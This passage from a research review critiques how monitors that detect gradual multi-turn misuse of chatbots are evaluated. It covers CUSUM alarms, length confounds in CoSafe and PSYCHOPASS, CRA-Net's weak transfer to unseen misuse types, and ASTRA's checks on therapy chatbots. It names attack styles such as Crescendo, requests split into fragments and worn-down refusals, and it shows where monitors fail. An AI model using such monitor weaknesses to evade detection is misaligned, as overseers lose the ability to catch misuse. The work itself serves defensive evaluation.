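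- A correct decision to stay silent costs nothing.
- A miss costs 1.
- A false alarm costs a fixed amount c, which the organisers choose.
- A correct alarm after k posts, or turns, costs 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − o)).

Here o is the number of turns at which the delay penalty reaches one half. With o = 5, a correct alarm receives a penalty of about 0.12 after three turns, 0.50 after five and 0.95 after eight. The ERDE is the average penalty over all cases, so lower is better.

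On conversations A, B and C, the fixed threshold of 0.45 raises alarms at turns 9, 6 and 5, with ERDE penalties of 0.98, 0.73 and c, where c is the penalty for a false alarm. CUSUM raises alarms at turn 9 in A and turn 8 in B, with penalties of 0.98 and 0.95, and raises none in C. CUSUM therefore has the lower total penalty if c is above about 0.22, and the fixed threshold does if c is below that. Changing c can therefore reverse a ranking of monitors by ERDE.

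CUSUM's total of 1.93 is also barely better than the 2 for a monitor that never raises an alarm, because ERDE counts turns from the start of the conversation. B becomes risky only at turn 6, so even an alarm on that turn gets a penalty of 0.73. Counting from the start makes sense when each person has one label and nobody knows when the trouble began. With onset labels, k can count from the onset turn instead. CUSUM's alarm in B then comes on the third risky turn and gets a penalty of 0.12.

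The choice of midpoint also needs to be justified. A midpoint of 5 may be suitable when a user is extracting a dangerous procedure. With a midpoint of 50, which eRisk has also used, an alarm at turn 8 incurs almost no penalty, which may be more suitable for harm that builds over months.

### When length gives the answer away

Even a good measure can mislead if harmful and harmless test conversations differ in something besides harm, such as length. If harmful conversations have 50 turns, harmless ones have ten, and every turn's score is pure noise from the same distribution, the harmful conversation in a pair will contain the highest score 50 times out of 60. A monitor that rates each conversation by its highest score would therefore get an AUC of 0.83 without detecting any harm.

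Mishra and colleagues ran into this problem with the CoSafe rollouts, a public collection of 1,800 conversations. All 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one, so counting turns separates the groups perfectly. The fixed-weight combination of the team's three drift signals had an AUC of 0.9999, but that could reflect the difference in length rather than an ability to detect drift.

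They then replaced the comparison conversations with 132 ordinary three-turn chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. The AUC fell to 0.083, far worse than chance. A threshold set on the CoSafe conversations also flagged all 120 ordinary chats in another sample.

Many of the one-turn conversations in CoSafe are direct attacks, so they aren't reliably harmless. GPT-4o-mini, judging whole transcripts, had an AUC of only 0.66, perhaps because it detected attacks in both the one-turn and multi-turn conversations. Simply counting turns can therefore score better on this test than a good judge.

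### Equal lengths and benign twins

Mishra and colleagues designed the Conversational Risk Accumulation benchmark to keep monitors from relying on conversation length or topic. Its first version pairs each of 600 harmful conversations with a benign one on a similar topic, which makes it harder for a monitor to succeed by recognising the subject. Every conversation has eight user turns, so a monitor that only counts turns can do no better than guess.

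The main detector, CRA-Net, is a small recurrent network that processes the turns in order and updates an internal summary after each one. Its inputs include the three drift signals, the length of each reply and the turn number. Training penalizes encoding length in the summary. A second version, CRA-Net DA, adds a similar penalty for encoding the type of misuse.

Equal lengths didn't remove every shortcut. The conversations came from a small stock of templates, and the most common user message appeared 200 times. Mishra and colleagues therefore made a second version in which GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased the templates. These are the results on 240 test conversations from each version:

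| Detector | AUC, original wording | AUC, paraphrased | False alarms at 90% power, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from opening request | 0.553 | 0.616 | 70.8% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole conversation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

CRA-Net's result on the original wording depended partly on the templates. CRA-Net DA was steadier. A version with neither penalty had a slightly higher AUC on the paraphrased conversations (0.931) but raised more false alarms, so the evidence for the second penalty is mixed.

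### Types of misuse the detector hasn't seen

A harder test leaves one type of misuse out of the training data and then tests the detector on that type alone. Mishra and colleagues did this with three types, then added two more and repeated it. These are CRA-Net's AUCs on the paraphrased conversations:

| Type left out of training | Trained on two other types | Trained on four other types |
|---|---|---|
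| Forbidden procedure in fragments | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| Refusals worn down | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Facts collected about a person | 0.076 | 0.418 |
| Harmful request within a role-play | – | 0.745 |
| Harmful request among long distractions | – | 0.636 |

An AUC far below 0.5 means the detector learned cues that predicted the opposite on the new type. Only worn-down refusals transferred well, probably because refusal language changes in similar ways whatever the subject.

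Mishra and colleagues report that the average rose from 0.384 to 0.628 with more training types, but part of this rise comes from adding two easier types to the average. For the original three, it rose from 0.384 to 0.586. More variety in training still seems to help, but 0.586 is close to guessing. They therefore describe CRA-Net as a detector for familiar kinds of misuse rather than a general one.

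### Transfer to human-written attacks

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether training on artificial conversations carries over to attacks they describe as human-written. They combined the 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe with 222 ordinary ShareGPT chats, all with three user turns. CRA-Net was trained only on the artificial conversations. The test also included Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) and Llama Guard 3 (one billion), which are general safety classifiers that read the whole conversation.

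| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.929 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 |
| Three drift signals, fixed weights | 0.063 |

CRA-Net's score of 0.919 measures only how well it ranks conversations. With the threshold carried over from the artificial conversations, it caught 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. With a threshold chosen on the new conversations, it would catch 90% of the attacks but flag 16.2% of the ordinary chats.

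The last row of the table suggests that a score may separate the attacks from the ordinary chats without measuring harm. The fixed-weight score was so consistently wrong that reversing it would give an AUC of 0.937, higher than either version of CRA-Net. The attacks and the ordinary chats come from different collections, so they may differ in many ways unrelated to harm, such as how many people and places they mention. CRA-Net couldn't have learned these differences from the test data, but its score may still respond to some of them. A fairer test would use attacks and harmless conversations from the same users or the same service.

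One of the Qwen3Guard figures must also be wrong. Mishra and colleagues list a false-alarm rate of 100% at 90% power, but with an AUC of 0.997, that rate could be at most about 3%.

The recommended setting for CRA-Net DA has a similar inconsistency. At a threshold of 0.476, CRA-Net DA caught 90% of the harmful benchmark conversations and flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats in a larger ShareGPT sample. At 0.492, it reportedly caught 100% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the ordinary chats. Raising a threshold can't make a detector catch more harmful conversations, so these figures can't describe the same detector on the same test. When CRA-Net DA used a threshold from the first benchmark version, its false-alarm rate on ordinary chats was 0% according to the text and 60% according to the table. The claim of perfect detection with almost no false alarms needs to be checked with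 an independent rerun.

### Whether a dedicated trajectory model is worth building

On accuracy, these results give little reason to prefer a model that receives only a few numbers per turn. Qwen3Guard, which processes the text, had an AUC of 1.000 within each of the five types of misuse without training on the benchmark. CRA-Net was trained on all five types, and its AUC ranged from 0.864 to 0.998.

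Mishra and colleagues argue that CRA-Net is faster, easier to explain, and able to produce scores during the conversation. The network takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation. But computing its inputs took 73 milliseconds for each new turn at that length and 1.7 seconds at 128 turns, because the software reprocesses the growing conversation. Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read an eight-turn transcript. Mishra and colleagues say Qwen3Guard takes roughly 1.2 seconds per conversation, which would make it slower, but their timing table has no measurement for it. An operator can also get a score at every turn from a classifier that reads whole conversations, by running it on the conversation up to that turn.

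The case for signals that an auditor can inspect is stronger. A reviewer who can trace an alarm back to disclosures about one named person knows where to start investigating. The signals must be reliable, though, and the keyword-based refusal signal isn't.

Training a model specifically for conversations can still work, as Hu and colleagues showed. But their model uses the text of each message, so its results don't show that a series of risk scores contains enough information.

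### What remains after removing length

Length caused the same problem in a study of which attacks succeed. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, treated each conversation as a path through embedding space, with one point per message. They measured the path's shape, such as its total length, how directly it went from start to finish, and the longest run of steps without an increase along one dimension. They then used simple classifiers to try to predict from these measurements whether an attack would succeed.

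The data came from 7,525 automated attacks on four language models. The attacker used Crescendo, a method that starts with harmless questions and builds on each answer. An attack ended when a judge decided it had succeeded, or after eight turns. The classifiers had an AUC of 0.991, which did not change when Ozmen and Majumdar removed the number of turns from the inputs. Failed attacks used all eight turns, while successful ones took 3.3 on average. The length of the path indicated the number of turns almost as well as a direct count.

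Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the embedding method and classifier. With only the first two turns, it was still 0.61. Llama Guard 4 was at chance (0.49) when given the first four turns.

They estimate that length accounted for about 95% of the original signal. The estimate uses the relation

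AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. An AUC of 0.991 corresponds to d = 3.35, and 0.70 to d = 0.74. The squares of the distances add up if length and shape are independent within each group and normally distributed, so shape contributes 0.74²/3.35² ≈ 5%.

The 95% figure is rough because the two AUCs describe different sets of conversations. Only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successful attacks lasted six turns, while nearly all the failed ones did. The remaining signal therefore comes from the slowest 12% of successes, and nobody knows whether it would be stronger or weaker in the faster ones.

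The signal may also have causes other than the attacker's progress. If the four models differ in how easily they give in and how long their replies are, a classifier could do better than chance by recognising the model. Ozmen and Majumdar also ran two attacks for each harmful aim, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Testing within a single model, on aims that were not in the training set, would address both concerns.

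The study's largest gap for testing a monitor is that it includes no harmless conversations. It compares attacks that worked with attacks that didn't, so it can't show whether an attack follows a different path from a harmless conversation, such as one about planning a holiday. The drop from 0.991 to 0.70 is still a useful warning, and Ozmen and Majumdar sensibly recommend reporting results both with and without equal conversation lengths.

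### Validating a monitor for mental-health chatbots

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor with a different purpose. The application, ASTRA, gives GPT-5 a finished conversation and written definitions, and asks which of eight kinds of risk the conversation contains. Four concern the user and include thoughts of self-harm, while the other four concern the AI therapist and include flirting and responding poorly to thoughts of self-harm.

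Three clinicians wrote the 100 test conversations. They aimed for half the conversations to have 15 to 30 turns and the other half 31 to 60. They also aimed for half the risks to be subtle, such as a user describing life as pointless. Two other people, one of them a licensed clinician, labelled each conversation, and a third person decided the 49 of 800 labels on which they disagreed.

ASTRA found every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm and raised no false alarms for that category. It was worse at judging the AI therapist:

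| Kind of risk | Share found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| User: thoughts of self-harm | 100% | 0% |
| User: thoughts of harming others | 94% | 2% |
| Therapist: poor response to self-harm | 74% | 0% |
| Therapist: poor response to harming others | 93% | 1% |
| Therapist: rude or otherwise inappropriate | 68% | 1% |

The 74% corresponds to 17 of 23 conversations, so ASTRA missed six in which the therapist chatbot handled self-harm badly. These may be the most important cases for a developer, because they show the chatbot failing a person at risk. After harm to minors was added to the definitions at the last minute, the share of rude or inappropriate replies that ASTRA found fell from 79% to 55%. But the 55% comes from a second set of 50 conversations with only 11 such cases, so chance could explain the drop.

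ASTRA made 27 errors in 800 labels (3.4%), eight for each of 100 conversations, and 22 of the conversations had at least one error. Independent errors at that rate would affect about 24% of conversations, so the errors accumulated about as much as expected from eight separate checks. Szoke and colleagues conclude instead that errors don't accumulate substantially when one conversation gets eight checks.

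The labellers used the same written definitions as ASTRA, so their agreement with it shows that GPT-5 can apply those definitions much as people do, but not that the definitions cover the right risks. The sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in about 79 conversations without user self-harm, the true rate could still be almost 5%, which would produce thousands of false alarms per 100,000 conversations. Szoke and colleagues say that ASTRA isn't ready for real-world use. Their labels also cover only whole conversations, so the study can't measure how early ASTRA would detect a problem.

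### A sound test

A test should always include two simple baselines. One scores each turn alone and takes the highest score, which shows whether combining turns helps. The other gives a good scorer the whole conversation so far at every turn, which shows whether a time-series method improves on reading the text. All the monitors need thresholds that give the same false-alarm rate on the same calibration conversations.

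Shuffling the turns tests whether a monitor depends on their order. If it separates harmful from harmless conversations equally well after a random shuffle, it measures how much risk a conversation contains rather than how the risk develops. Whether CUSUM passes this test depends on the data. When B's scores are reversed, it raises its alarm at turn 3. When B's low and high scores alternate, with each group kept in its original order, it raises its alarm at turn 10. It catches B in both cases, so only the timing of the alarm shows that the order has changed.

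A developer can shuffle local scores directly, but for context-conditioned scores the developer has to shuffle the text and score it again, because each original score already reflects the order of the turns before it. Shuffling may itself raise the scores by making the text look strange, so the developer also has to shuffle and rescore the harmless conversations.

All prefixes of a conversation belong on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, a detector may be trained on a conversation's first seven turns and tested on the eighth. Holding out entire collections as well shows whether the detector has learned to recognise the style of the collections it was trained on. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that overlapped with the training set, for example by sharing an opening or final user message, but many of the same public collections still appear in both sets.

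Tests should measure false alarms on ordinary traffic as well as on benign twins, because twins are deliberately difficult and rare in practice. Mishra and colleagues used 1,000 ShareGPT chats but first removed any that contained unsafe keywords. That filter probably removes chats like the novelist's, which cause many of the false alarms. Even if a monitor raises no false alarms in 1,000 chats, its true false-alarm rate could be 0.3%. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, that rate would mean three false alarms for every harmful conversation.

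An evaluation should report results for long conversations separately, with a false-alarm rate at each of several lengths. Hu and colleagues included 278 long harmless conversations of up to 102 messages for this purpose. But their detector reads only the last 24 messages, so the test can't show whether the detector would connect a remark at the start with a request at the end.

The four main studies in this section meet these conditions to different degrees:

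| Study | Highest-turn baseline | Whole-text baseline | Test of order | New sources | Ordinary traffic | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Topic distance only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, filtered | No |
| Hu and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Szoke and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

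Schirmer and colleagues compared alarm rules against baselines more fairly than any of these tests did, because every rule received the same scores for the conversation so far. The tests of SafeDream and *Time-to-Inconsistency* covered only short conversations.

None of the four studies shuffled the turns. Hu and colleagues came closest with the averaging version of their detector, which ignores message order. Its AUC was 0.960, compared with 0.987 for the full model. So most of the separation between jailbreaks and safe conversations on that benchmark doesn't require knowing the order of the messages. The full model also differs in other ways, such as its access to individual words, so the gap may not be due to order.
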